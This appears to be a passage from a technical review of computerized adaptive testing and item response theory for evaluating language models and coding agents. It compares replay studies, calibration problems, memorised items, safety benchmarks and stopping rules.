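Researchers divide the models into two groups and use the larger group's answers to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item. They then run the usual adaptive test on each remaining model, except that the computer looks up the model's stored answer to each item instead of asking for a new one. The test stops after perhaps 30 items, and the researchers compare the ability estimate with the model's result on the whole benchmark.

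A fair comparison also needs a random test of the same length. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives the random tests the same calibration as the adaptive ones, so any difference in accuracy must come from the choice of items.

The full result is a substitute for the true ability, which nobody knows. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) doesn't need the true ability, because it aims only to reproduce the ranking that a full evaluation would give. *Position* (2023) gets a known ability by simulation. It estimates abilities from models' answers to a mathematics benchmark, treats those estimates as the truth and generates new answers from them. Simulated answers fit the IRT model perfectly, but the real answers used in a replay may not.

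When the answers are stored, a model's answer to a given item never changes, so luck depends on which items come first. A weak model may get a hard item right because its training data included a similar one, and a strong model may be marked wrong on an easy item because the answer key has an error. If the computer happens to pick several such items at the beginning, the model has a misleading start.

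Most of the benchmarks in these studies are now too easy for the leading models, so the results are evidence about the testing method rather than about current models.

### Separating the scoring from the choice of items

Unlike an ordinary short benchmark, an adaptive test scores the answers with IRT and chooses the items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, measured these two effects separately. They calibrated the items on 102 language models from a public leaderboard and tested the method on six others. They used 61 to 94 checkpoints of each test model, which are copies saved at intervals during training, so the copies ranged from nearly random to fully trained. They fitted a separate 2PL model to each of the six benchmarks, and the computer always chose the most informative item.

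They judged the scores by how well those scores predicted a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same kind of ability. The table shows the average difference between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank by accuracy on that second benchmark.

| Items | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, IRT score | Adaptive items, IRT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
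| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 10 items, IRT scoring reduced the distance by 5.9 places, and adaptive choice reduced it by another 4.0. With 500 items, the reductions were 0.7 and 0.1. More than half of the benefit came from the scoring at both test lengths, and adaptive choice mattered mainly in very short tests.

Even a perfect measurement on one benchmark would not predict a model's rank on another exactly. With adaptive selection, the prediction error hardly changes between 50 and 500 items, so the smallest achievable error is probably about 8 places, and 10 adaptive items come within 2 places of that. Doubling the number of random items from 50 to 100 made the percentage-correct prediction worse, which should not happen on average, so a difference of a place or two may be chance.

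*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also found that the gains over random choice shrank as more items were used. With few items, choosing them by Fisher information gave much smaller errors than choosing at random. From about 64 items on, the baseline selection methods did about as well as random choice, and only the best adaptive rule kept a consistent advantage.

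Hofmann and colleagues also measured how smoothly the scores rose during training. They added up the sizes of all the changes between successive checkpoints, whether up or down, and divided the total by the net change from the first checkpoint to the last. A steady rise gives a value of about 1.

| Items | Random items, IRT score | Adaptive items, IRT score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
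| 100 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints bears more directly on early luck. Their abilities are almost the same, so if misleading starts often left a lasting error, scores would jump from one checkpoint to the next. Adaptive selection made these jumps smaller at every test length. But the total up-and-down movement of a 10-item score was still nearly 11 times its net change, so a single score from such a short test is not reliable.

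The test also cannot detect some bad starts. Every adaptive test on a given benchmark began with the same item, and neighbouring checkpoints tend to give the same answers. A misleading start could therefore affect a whole series of checkpoints in the same way, and the curve would look smooth even though every score on it was wrong.

Adaptive selection nearly eliminated one source of bad luck, items with wrong answer keys. Hofmann and colleagues counted these items in tests drawn from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. Random 100-item tests contained 0.75 of them on average, while adaptive tests of the same length contained 0.01. A wrong key makes strong models fail as often as weak ones, so the item has low discrimination and the adaptive test rarely selects it. A strong model is then much less likely to lose credit for a correct answer early in the test.

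### A precision target and the errors behind it

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used far more models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. For each of five benchmarks, they calibrated a 3PL model on 3,467 to 4,680 language models and tested their system, ATLAS, on 386 to 521 others.

ATLAS starts with an ability estimate of 0 and gives the item whose difficulty is closest to 0. After each answer, it updates the distribution of ability, takes the mean as its new estimate, and picks the next item at random from the five most informative unused ones. It stops when the standard error falls below a target of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but never before 30 items or after 500.

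The 30-item minimum is one of the few precautions against early luck in this literature. Li and colleagues set it to keep the test from ending too soon because of "lucky guesses" or very informative first items. It had a large effect on test length. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a description, the tests with targets of 0.2 and 0.3 both averaged 30 items, because nearly all of them had met their target by then and continued only to reach the minimum.

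The next table shows the average error with the strictest target. The error is the distance between the adaptive estimate and an estimate from the whole bank.

| Benchmark | Items in the bank | Items used | Error, adaptive | Error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
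| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| ARC (school science) | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 |

ATLAS matched or beat the random tests with fewer items. On GSM8K it only matched them, and a fixed set of 249 items chosen by an earlier method had a lower error, 0.096.

Most people who use benchmarks want a percentage score rather than an ability estimate. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of an AI agent, points out that the percentage correct on the chosen items is no use for this, because the computer picks informative items instead of representative ones. Li and colleagues therefore combine the observed answers with the model's predicted chance of success on every unused item. Adaptive selection loses most of its advantage on this measure. The 100 random items, scored in the same general way, predicted the full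 percentage slightly better than ATLAS on three of the five benchmarks. On GSM8K, the average error was 2.6 percentage points for the random items and 3.9 for ATLAS.

The errors are also larger than the precision target suggests. If errors follow a normal curve with a standard error of 0.1, their average size should be about 0.08. On HellaSwag the average was 0.157, nearly twice as large.

Much of that gap comes from using two different estimators. ATLAS uses a prior for its own estimates, but the whole-bank reference uses a corrected form of maximum likelihood without a prior. When Li and colleagues recalculated the reference with the same estimator as the adaptive test, the HellaSwag error fell to 0.087, which is about what the target implies. With 5,600 answers, the choice of estimator should hardly matter for a typical model, so the difference probably comes from very weak or very strong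 models, for which few items are informative.

The same correction did not help on every benchmark. The error was still 0.136 on WinoGrande and 0.138 on GSM8K, so the estimated uncertainty was too low there. This could happen because the item parameters are inaccurate or because the answers don't fit the 3PL model.

The guessing parameter is a particular weak point. Li and colleagues warn that for an AI model it may reflect memorised text or a preference for certain answers, rather than random guessing. When they used a 2PL model, which leaves this parameter out, the ability errors at the strictest target were smaller on four of the five benchmarks, but the tests were longer, for example 81 items instead of 41 on HellaSwag.

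### How fast such a test could recover

The HellaSwag results also show how discriminating the items are. A standard error of 0.1 requires 100 units of information. If 41 items provide that, each gives about 2.4 units on average, so under a 2PL model with well-matched items, the discrimination must be about 3.1. Allowing for guessing, it would have to be higher.

These are the conditions under which Chang and Ying expected slow recovery. The differential equation for well-matched items gives a rough idea of what would remain of an early error by the end of a 41-item test:

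| Error after 5 items (logits) | Error after 41 items (logits) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 2.0 | 0.72 |

With such items the standard error after five answers is about 0.29, so an error of 0.6, or about two standard errors, is ordinary bad luck. The test would reduce that error to less than its target of 0.1. An error of 2 logits would leave the final estimate seven standard errors off. If the calibration is right, luck should almost never produce an error that large, but several wrong answer keys or memorised items might.

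ATLAS's minimum length would not help much in this last case. Errors shrink slowly after many answers to discriminating items, so ten extra items after the thirtieth would remove only a small part of the remaining error.

### Models unlike those in the calibration

A random split puts close relatives of the test models in the calibration group, because leaderboards contain many variants of the same few models. Li and colleagues tried two harder splits on ARC. In one, they removed all 321 models of the Mixtral family from the calibration group and tested only those. In the other, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones.

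| Target standard error | Random split | Mixtral family held out | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.162 |

Holding out a family of models made almost no difference. For later models, the ability error was 31% to 50% larger. That result is still usable, but it covers one benchmark and a short period. A calibration that is slightly wrong for newer models also makes it harder to tell a misleading start from a real change in what the models can do. Another problem with much stronger models is that the bank has no items hard enough for them.

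### Ten or twenty answers

A weakness in most replays is that the adaptive test and the full result share answers. Forty-one shared answers out of 5,600 are too few to matter, but in a small bank the overlap matters a great deal, because a lucky answer raises both the estimate and the reference and so never shows up as an error. Li and colleagues also ran ATLAS on single subjects from MMLU. For computer security, with a target of 0.1, the test used all 84 items in the bank. Both estimates therefore came from the same 84 answers, so the error, which was 0.019, could hardly have been large.

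Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, avoided this by judging the estimates on separate items. They trained their system on 3,048 language models and then tested 200 others. The system could select any of 7,618 stored answers. For five benchmarks, the researchers compared its predictions with the models' accuracy on items outside that pool.

SkillEval estimates 100 separate skills, such as particular kinds of mathematics, instead of a single ability. It gives priority to items that involve several skills and that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. Its estimates start from the average profile of the training models. Because the method accounts for which skills tend to go together, one answer can change the estimates of many skills.

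| Answers used | Average error in the benchmark score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| 10, adaptive | 6.8 |
| 20, adaptive | 6.1 |
| 100, random | 6.1 |
| 500, random | 4.9 |
| All 7,618 | 4.2 |

Arda and colleagues found that adaptive selection had a smaller error than random selection at every number of answers they tried, from 5 to 500. Ten adaptive answers did about as well as 50 random ones, and 20 did as well as 100. Even the full pool left an error of 4.2 points, so the first ten adaptive answers removed about half of the error that more answers could remove.

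The starting profile accounts for part of this success. With no answers, it predicted the scores to within 9.5 points on average. Counting correct answers was less accurate than that until somewhere between 100 and 500 answers. A strong prior like this also limits the effect of a few lucky answers, at least for models close to the average.

*Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, the medical study mentioned in the section on priors, used 2,815 exam questions calibrated on more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. Its clearest comparison of adaptive and random question selection used 3,600 simulated examinees, with abilities spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5. After 50 questions, the root mean square error was 0.398 logits with adaptive selection and 0.506 with random selection. The adaptive tests needed an average of 58 questions to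 reach a standard error of 0.316, compared with 89 for the random tests.

The study then tested 38 real language models. Each model answered the whole bank and then took a separate adaptive test that began with a random item, so this was not strictly a replay. The adaptive tests averaged 37 items, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.988 with the full-bank estimates. Their error was 0.150, compared with 0.174 for random tests. They ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank did.

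These last results look too good. Several models had full-bank estimates only 0.01 logits apart, so errors of 0.150 should have changed the order of at least some of them. The error is also about half of what the stopping rule implies. Two models had the same adaptive estimate of 1.43 but had answered 88% and 76% of their items correctly. Because most items in the bank have nearly the same difficulty, Wright's formula would put those models about 0.9 logits apart. Sorting the two lists of estimates separately before comparing them would produce all of these results. Whatever the explanation, the simulated comparison is safer to rely on.

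### Safety benchmarks

In a safety benchmark, the "correct" response is usually to refuse a harmful request. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Hofmann and colleagues' method to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly held out 10 models, calibrated on the rest and checked how well a short test reproduced the ranking of those 10. The table shows the average rank correlation at the length where the adaptive test first reached 0.90, or at the longest length tried if it never did.

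| Benchmark | Items in the benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench, six answers were enough. On HarmBench adaptive choice brought no benefit.

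The SafetyBench result is more worrying, because the adaptive test stayed inaccurate even with thousands of items. With 19 items it reached about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random choice. But it had hardly improved by 68 items, and with over 3,000 it reached only 0.82, while random tests passed 0.90 with about 556.

Early luck probably did not cause this apparent failure to recover. Spagliardi and colleagues also gave every model the same fixed selection of the most informative items, and it did no better than 0.82. Random items with IRT scores reached 0.97, so the scoring was not the cause either. The problem must be the preference for items with high estimated information. Only 29 models had answered SafetyBench, which left 19 for calibration after 10 were held out. With so few models, many items will seem highly discriminating by chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns about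 the same danger with small samples.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, reaches a similar general conclusion. Adaptively chosen items may not represent the full benchmark, so a reliable score needs a suitable correction and, for some methods, good calibration data.

A high rank correlation can also hide a large ranking error for one model. If nine of ten models are in the right order and the tenth is ranked three places too low, the correlation is still 0.93.

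### No forced starts

The studies by Hofmann, Li, Arda, Spagliardi and their colleagues, like the medical study, let the models' own answers determine how each test began. Each reported averages over all its tests, combining lucky and unlucky starts. Rulison and Loken, by contrast, forced lucky or unlucky starts on simulated examinees.

Such averages are only indirect evidence about recovery. If one test in 50 starts badly and ends with an extra error of 0.5 logits, the average error rises by only 0.01 logits, which is the size of the chance error in the HellaSwag average.

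A test of six or ten items has almost no time to recover from a misleading start, so if its scores are accurate on average, such starts must be uncommon. However, average accuracy doesn't show what happens to a model that has one.

Li and colleagues' figures hint that errors are unusually large for some models. They report a standard error with each average error, and multiplying it by the square root of the number of test models gives the standard deviation of the individual errors. If the errors followed a normal curve, that standard deviation would be about 0.8 times the average error. A higher ratio means that a minority of models have much larger errors than the rest.

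| Benchmark | Ratio, adaptive (target 0.1) | Ratio, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| ARC | 1.5 | 0.8 |

On WinoGrande, HellaSwag and ARC, adaptive testing reduced the average error but made large errors more prominent. On WinoGrande, the adaptive tests did worse than the random ones by root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight. It comes to about 0.31 for the adaptive tests and 0.23 for the random ones. The pattern remains when the reference uses the same estimator as the adaptive test.

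Early luck could be the cause, but so could very weak models, whose ability is hard to estimate from multiple-choice items, or badly calibrated items that the computer chose too often. The averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

One way to reduce the risk is to delay adaptive selection. In a replay on 100 competition mathematics problems in Xu, Liu and colleagues' *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), every AI model answers the same first 10 questions before the computer starts to choose. A lucky answer among those 10 still counts towards the score, but it cannot immediately lead the computer to choose nine unsuitable questions. Xu and colleagues used this design to compare two scoring models, one of which also accounts for how long the AI model reasons, so they did not measure whether the fixed opening helps.

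Stored answers would allow a more direct test of early luck than GMAC could run with exam records, because a model's answer to every item is already on file. A researcher could reverse the model's first two answers, let the computer choose the remaining items using the model's real answers, and measure how much of the error is left after 20, 40 or 80 items.

Bad starts that occur naturally would also be easy to collect. ATLAS picks at random among five items, so repeated runs on the same model differ. A hundred runs on each of the 386 HellaSwag test models would give 38,600 tests. If one in 50 began badly, there would be about 770 bad starts to study, without any new queries to the models.

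## New AI models and agents outside the calibration data

Most of the models in the replays resembled the models that supplied the difficulty values, but a newly released model may not. The ability estimate recovers from a lucky start only if the model fails the hard items that follow, and those items are rated hard based on how the calibration models answered them. If the new model can answer them for some reason other than high ability, its estimate stays high.

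### Memorised hard items

Suppose a language model has a true ability of 0, and its training data included 40% of the bank's items above difficulty 1, with their answers. It always gets those items right and answers all others as the Rasch model predicts. On items of difficulty 2, its average chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.12, or 47%, instead of 12%.

Early luck has left the estimate at 2 after five items. The table shows the estimate's average path from there, using the same approximation as for the ordinary Rasch test.

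| Items answered | Error, nothing memorised (logits) | Error, hard items memorised (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.93 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 1.82 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 1.78 |

The estimate is moving toward 1.6, the level at which this model gets half its items right. More items won't correct the error, because each one near that level has the same 40% chance of being memorised. After 40 items the computer would report a standard error of about 0.32, so the score would look precise despite being nearly six standard errors too high.

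With an ordinary start, the same model would mostly get items near difficulty 0. It has memorised none of those, so the estimate would stay close to its true ability. The estimate can therefore settle at either of two levels, depending on early luck.

Running the whole bank would not expose the problem, because the memorised items raise the full-bank estimate to about 0.8 if the difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3. A researcher who used that estimate as the reference would conclude that the correct score from the test with the ordinary start was too low.

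If the model had memorised 20% of the items at every level of difficulty, its ability estimate would drift to about 0.5 logits too high, whether or not it had a lucky start.

### Strengths in a different order

Items can also be easier or harder for a new model than their recorded difficulties, for legitimate reasons. If these differences are scattered and cancel out at every level, further answers still correct the estimate, but more slowly. For example, if the differences are typically 1 logit, the model's success depends less sharply on recorded difficulty, and the pull towards its true ability is about 15% weaker.

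The problem is worse when a model's departures from the calibration follow subject matter. For example, a bank's hard items might be mostly mathematics, and a model might be 2 logits better at mathematics than at anything else. After a lucky start, the model receives mathematics items and answers enough of them correctly to keep receiving them. After an ordinary start, it receives items from other subjects. Further answers then confirm whichever score the start produced. Each score is accurate for the subject matter it covers, but it is a mistake to treat the two as measures of a single ability.

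Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, found a contrast of this kind among nine language models. Qwen3-30B-A3B ranked first at refusing harmful requests, with an ability of 1.41 logits, but last at answering harmless requests that look dangerous, with an ability of −1.35. On a test that mixed the two, this model's score would depend heavily on which kind of item the computer happened to choose. The researchers calibrated each category separately, along with two others: following instructions with constraints, and sycophancy resistance (sticking to a correct answer when the user pushes back).

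Even within one category, the order of difficulty varied between models. Wang and colleagues had each model attempt every item 40 times, hid a tenth of the pass rates and predicted them from the rest. The Rasch predictions were typically off by 22 to 26 percentage points, while chance variation over 40 attempts would account for at most about 8. Errors in the difficulty values explain some of the remaining error, since each item had results from at most nine models. IRT models with more parameters didn't solve the problem, and their predictions were worse in three of the four categories.

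### Related items that fail together

Tasks for AI agents often share a code repository, a set of tools or a grading program. An agent that cannot install one project's software will fail every task from that project, however easy the tasks are. The usual IRT models treat those failures as independent evidence about ability.

Further answers from the same project repeat this error, so the test needs answers from other projects to correct it. The maximum-information rule does not require the computer to switch projects after a failure.

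If a test has 40 well-matched tasks, five from each of eight projects, and the surprises within a project have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the estimate is 2.2 times what the computer calculates. The true standard error is about 0.47 logits instead of 0.32. The model's probabilities also greatly understate the chance of an early run of failures from one project.

A biased grader is harder to recover from because it can affect every item. Wang and colleagues used AI models to write and grade items in three of their four categories, and acknowledge that repeated attempts do not remove consistent grading bias.

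### Items that no calibration model solved

When every calibration model fails an item, the Rasch model's best-fitting difficulty for that item is infinite. A prior keeps the estimate finite, but all such items then get the same estimate because their records are identical. An item slightly too hard for the best calibration model therefore gets the same difficulty estimate as one that is practically impossible.

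Suppose the shared difficulty value is 4, and a new model takes a test made up only of these items and solves 60% of them. Its estimate settles near 4.4. If the bank had contained more of the nearly impossible items, the same model might have solved 30%, and its estimate would have settled near 3.2. More answers average out a lucky draw from the group, but they can't correct the wrong difficulty values. The computer also can't adapt within the group, because the shared value doesn't show which unsolved items are harder.

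Wang and colleagues kept an item only if at least one calibration model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. Even among the items they kept, some difficulty estimates depended heavily on which models were included. Leaving out one calibration model changed a typical item's difficulty by only about 0.1 logits, but in every category at least one item's difficulty changed by more than 10 logits. Those items probably relied on a single model, without which the remaining models all passed the item or all failed it.

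These jumps had little effect on a score from the whole set of 183 to 416 items, and the omitted model's ability never changed by more than 0.08 logits. In a short adaptive test, though, one badly placed item near the beginning could matter more.

### Writing harder items when the bank runs out

Discarding unsolved items leaves a bank with nothing hard enough for a much stronger model. Wang and colleagues' method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, creates the missing items. A new model first takes an ordinary adaptive test. If its ability lies outside the range of the nine calibration models, a search program combines simple requests with complications, such as a length limit or a role-play scenario, to find about 50 items that the new model passes roughly half the time. The nine calibration models then attempt these items to place them on the existing scale.

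Repeating each item 40 times is valuable at this step. Falcon-H1R-7B scored about 2.2 logits above the strongest calibration model at refusing harmful requests, so that calibration model would pass a new item matched to Falcon's ability about 10% of the time. With a single attempt, it would usually fail and the item would look unsolvable, but with 40 attempts it should pass about four times.

The researchers tested five models from families that were not in the calibration group. With four categories per model, they had 20 abilities to estimate, and seven of these lay outside the calibrated range. They completed the extra step for six of the seven. In the table, "adaptive" estimates use the items that the adaptive test chose, and "full" estimates use the whole original bank. Both final estimates also include the new items.

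| Model and category | Adaptive, before | Full, before | Adaptive, after | Full, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, refusing harmful requests | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| phi-4, refusing harmful requests | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, refusing harmful requests | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, answering harmless requests | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
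| Falcon-H1R-7B, following instructions | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy resistance | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

The average gap between the adaptive and full estimates fell from 0.68 to 0.31 logits. Some of that drop is automatic because both final estimates include the new items. The gap hardly changed for phi-4.

The reported standard errors of the final estimates, 0.02 to 0.05 logits, are much smaller than most of these gaps. They are calculated as if the difficulties were exact and each of the 40 attempts at an item were separate evidence of ability. But if an item happens to suit a model unusually well, repeating it 40 times mostly measures that peculiarity precisely. A memorised answer is also likely to come out the same way on every attempt, so a tester needs different items to correct such errors.

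The last row also shows a weakness in deciding when to write new items. The calibrated range for sycophancy resistance ended at 2.18. The full estimate for Phi-4-reasoning-plus was well above that, but the adaptive estimate was inside the range. A check that used only the adaptive estimate would not have triggered new items, leaving an error of more than one logit.

### Random samples and stronger models

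A random sample avoids many of these problems because it doesn't use difficulty values. Early luck also doesn't affect which items come next. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?*, random sampling can remain competitive when new models are much better than old ones.

The survey takes this finding from *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, in which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a model's full benchmark score from 50 items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one experiment they split the models at random, and in the other they calibrated on the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table shows the average errors for five of the methods, in percentage points.

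| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, percentage correct | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample, regression on older models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRT prediction | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| IRT prediction combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The plain percentage from a random sample was the least accurate of the five methods when the new models were similar to the older ones, but only AIPW beat it when the new models were stronger. AIPW predicts the new model's result on every item from the older models' results, then uses the random sample to measure and remove the average error in those predictions. This correction limits the error when the older models are a poor guide to the new one.

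The regression did badly because it was fitted to weaker models, and the relationship between their answers to 50 questions and their full scores did not hold for better models. The IRT methods lost much less accuracy, perhaps because they can estimate an ability higher than that of every older model.

Zhang and colleagues also write that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even for similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points, but not for similar models. There, 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points, while the best method had an error of 2.7 with 50 items.

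*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) repeated the comparison on seven benchmarks, using 10% of the items in each. The paper's own method chooses items that predict the total score without duplicating one another. Its average error was 1.5 points on models similar to those used for calibration, but 10.5 points when it was calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on stronger ones. The error of random sampling rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 points, and AIPW again did slightly better.

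They also held out whole model families, which made little difference to most methods. Their own method's error stayed at 1.5 points. ATLAS also lost more accuracy on later models than on a new family. An unfamiliar developer therefore seems to reduce accuracy less than a jump in ability does.

All the methods in these two comparisons give every model the same fixed set of items, so the results apply only indirectly to adaptive tests. An adaptive test can give a strong model harder items, but it uses the old difficulty values both to choose items and to score answers. These studies did not try an adaptive test on the same split between weak and strong models, so it is unclear whether the benefit of harder items outweighs any error from relying more on the old values.

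### A head start for coding agents

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues report in *Agent Psychometrics* (2026) that testing one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming issues from Python projects, costs $350 to $500 on average. Shortening such a test therefore saves much more money than shortening a multiple-choice test.

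Ge and colleagues used the Rasch model but treated an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold. If the model and scaffold have each appeared in other agents, the sum predicts the ability of a new combination before it is tested. They centred a prior on this prediction and set its width from the errors of earlier predictions.

They tested the method on 30 combinations left out of the calibration, measuring error as the average distance from the ability that the whole benchmark gives. Before any task, the prediction had an error of 0.79 logits. Random selection with a weak prior needed about 10 tasks to get that close. Adaptive selection with the predicted prior had its largest advantage in the first few tasks. By about 40 tasks, all the methods had converged, including adaptive selection with a weak prior.

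An average error of 0.79 is about what a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 would give, and such a prior provides as much information as four well-matched tasks. Random selection probably needed 10 tasks because many randomly chosen tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given agent.

The prediction also reduces the effect of early luck. Suppose the first task matches the centre of the prior and the agent solves it by luck. The estimate rises by about 1.6 logits with the weak prior, whose standard deviation was 3, but by about 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1. If the prediction is wrong, however, the narrower prior slows the correction.

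This head start isn't available for a new language model or a new scaffold, because neither has an estimated ability to include in the sum. The 30 agents were new combinations of familiar parts, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model stronger than any in the calibration data. Ge and colleagues also warn that the sum may become less accurate as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

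Predicting difficulty from the task itself could separate tasks that no agent has solved, which otherwise share the top difficulty. Ge and colleagues made such predictions using the issue description, the repository, the tests and the reference solution. To test them, they paired successful runs with failed ones on tasks left out of the calibration. On SWE-bench Verified, the successful run had the higher predicted chance of success in 84% of pairs, compared with 72% when the prediction used only each agent's overall success rate. For unsolved tasks, the predictions would have to extend beyond the range in which agents' results can check them.

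### Choosing tasks before the agent starts

Choosing the tasks in advance, without using any agent's results, also keeps early luck from affecting the selection. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, November 2026) compared 14 ways of doing this on ten agent benchmarks, each with results from 12 to 101 agents.

Category Partition was often the most accurate strategy for estimating success rates. It groups tasks by features such as repository, type and length, then takes one from each group in turn. With a fifth of the tasks, it had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. Spreading the tasks over repositories also limits the harm from related tasks that fail together.

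In one example, an agent using GPT 5.2 Codex attempted 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the full result. One case is weak evidence, because a random sample of 100 tasks would come that close about one time in six. The median errors across many agents are better evidence for the method.

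Other strategies used a language model to rate the difficulty of each task and then selected the hardest. The same agent failed 53% of the tasks chosen this way, compared with 27% of tasks chosen at random. This helps developers find faults quickly, but the raw result would underestimate the agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

Asgari and colleagues did not include an adaptive test in the comparison, and Ge and colleagues compared theirs only with random selection. It is therefore unknown whether an adaptive test of a coding agent would beat a well-spread selection of the same size.

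## Deciding when to stop with few queries

Early luck does the most harm when the test ends before later answers can outweigh it. A tester who pays for every query to an AI model wants to stop early, so the stopping rule largely determines how much a misleading start affects the final score.

### How much precision a few items buy

With n well-matched Rasch items, the standard error is 2/√n logits, which matches the variance of 4/n in Chang and Ying's theorem. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. If every item has discrimination a, the standard error is 2/(a√n). *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* (Linacre, 2006) gives the Rasch figures, including those for tests designed for an 80% success rate.

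| Standard error (logits) | Items, a = 1 | Items, a = 2 | Items, a = 1, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 7 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 12 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 25 | 157 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 100 | 625 |

The shortest tests in the a = 2 column are optimistic, because after three answers the computer can't yet target discriminating items well.

Telling two models apart takes more items than measuring one, because both estimates contain error. If both models answer the same number of Rasch items, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single estimate. A gap of 1 logit between the estimates is then significant at the 5% level with 31 items per model, a gap of 0.5 with 123, and a gap of 0.2 with 769. On items of medium difficulty, 0.2 logits is a difference of about 5 percentage points in accuracy.

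Even those numbers are too low for planning. If the true gap is 0.5 logits, the estimated gap will fall below 0.5 half the time, so 123 items per model give only a 50% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance requires about 250 items per model.

### A small standard error after a lucky start

Under the Rasch model, the computer calculates the standard error from the item difficulties and the current ability estimate. Two people with the same items and the same estimate get the same standard error, even if one missed the easiest items and solved the hardest.

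The next table shows the average recovery for a person whose estimate is 2 logits too high after five Rasch items, calculated with the same approximation as before.

| Items answered | Reported standard error | Average error left from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 45 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A test that stops at a standard error of 0.5 would end after 16 items, or an item or two later because the opening items no longer match the estimate. The error from the misleading start would still be larger than the reported standard error. The error from the start shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the standard error shrinks as 1/√n, and the two are equal after about 35 items, which is close to ATLAS's minimum of 30.

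Under the 3PL model, a tester can calculate the standard error from how sharply the likelihood of the actual answers curves around its peak. With c = 0.25 and a = 1, a correct answer to an item 2 logits too hard subtracts 0.12 units of information instead of adding 0.03, so lucky guesses delay the end of the test. The delay is small on average. *Termination Criteria for Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2011) compared the two calculations in simulated pass-fail tests that used confidence intervals. The one based on actual answers needed an average of 54.6 items instead of 51.7 and was no more accurate.

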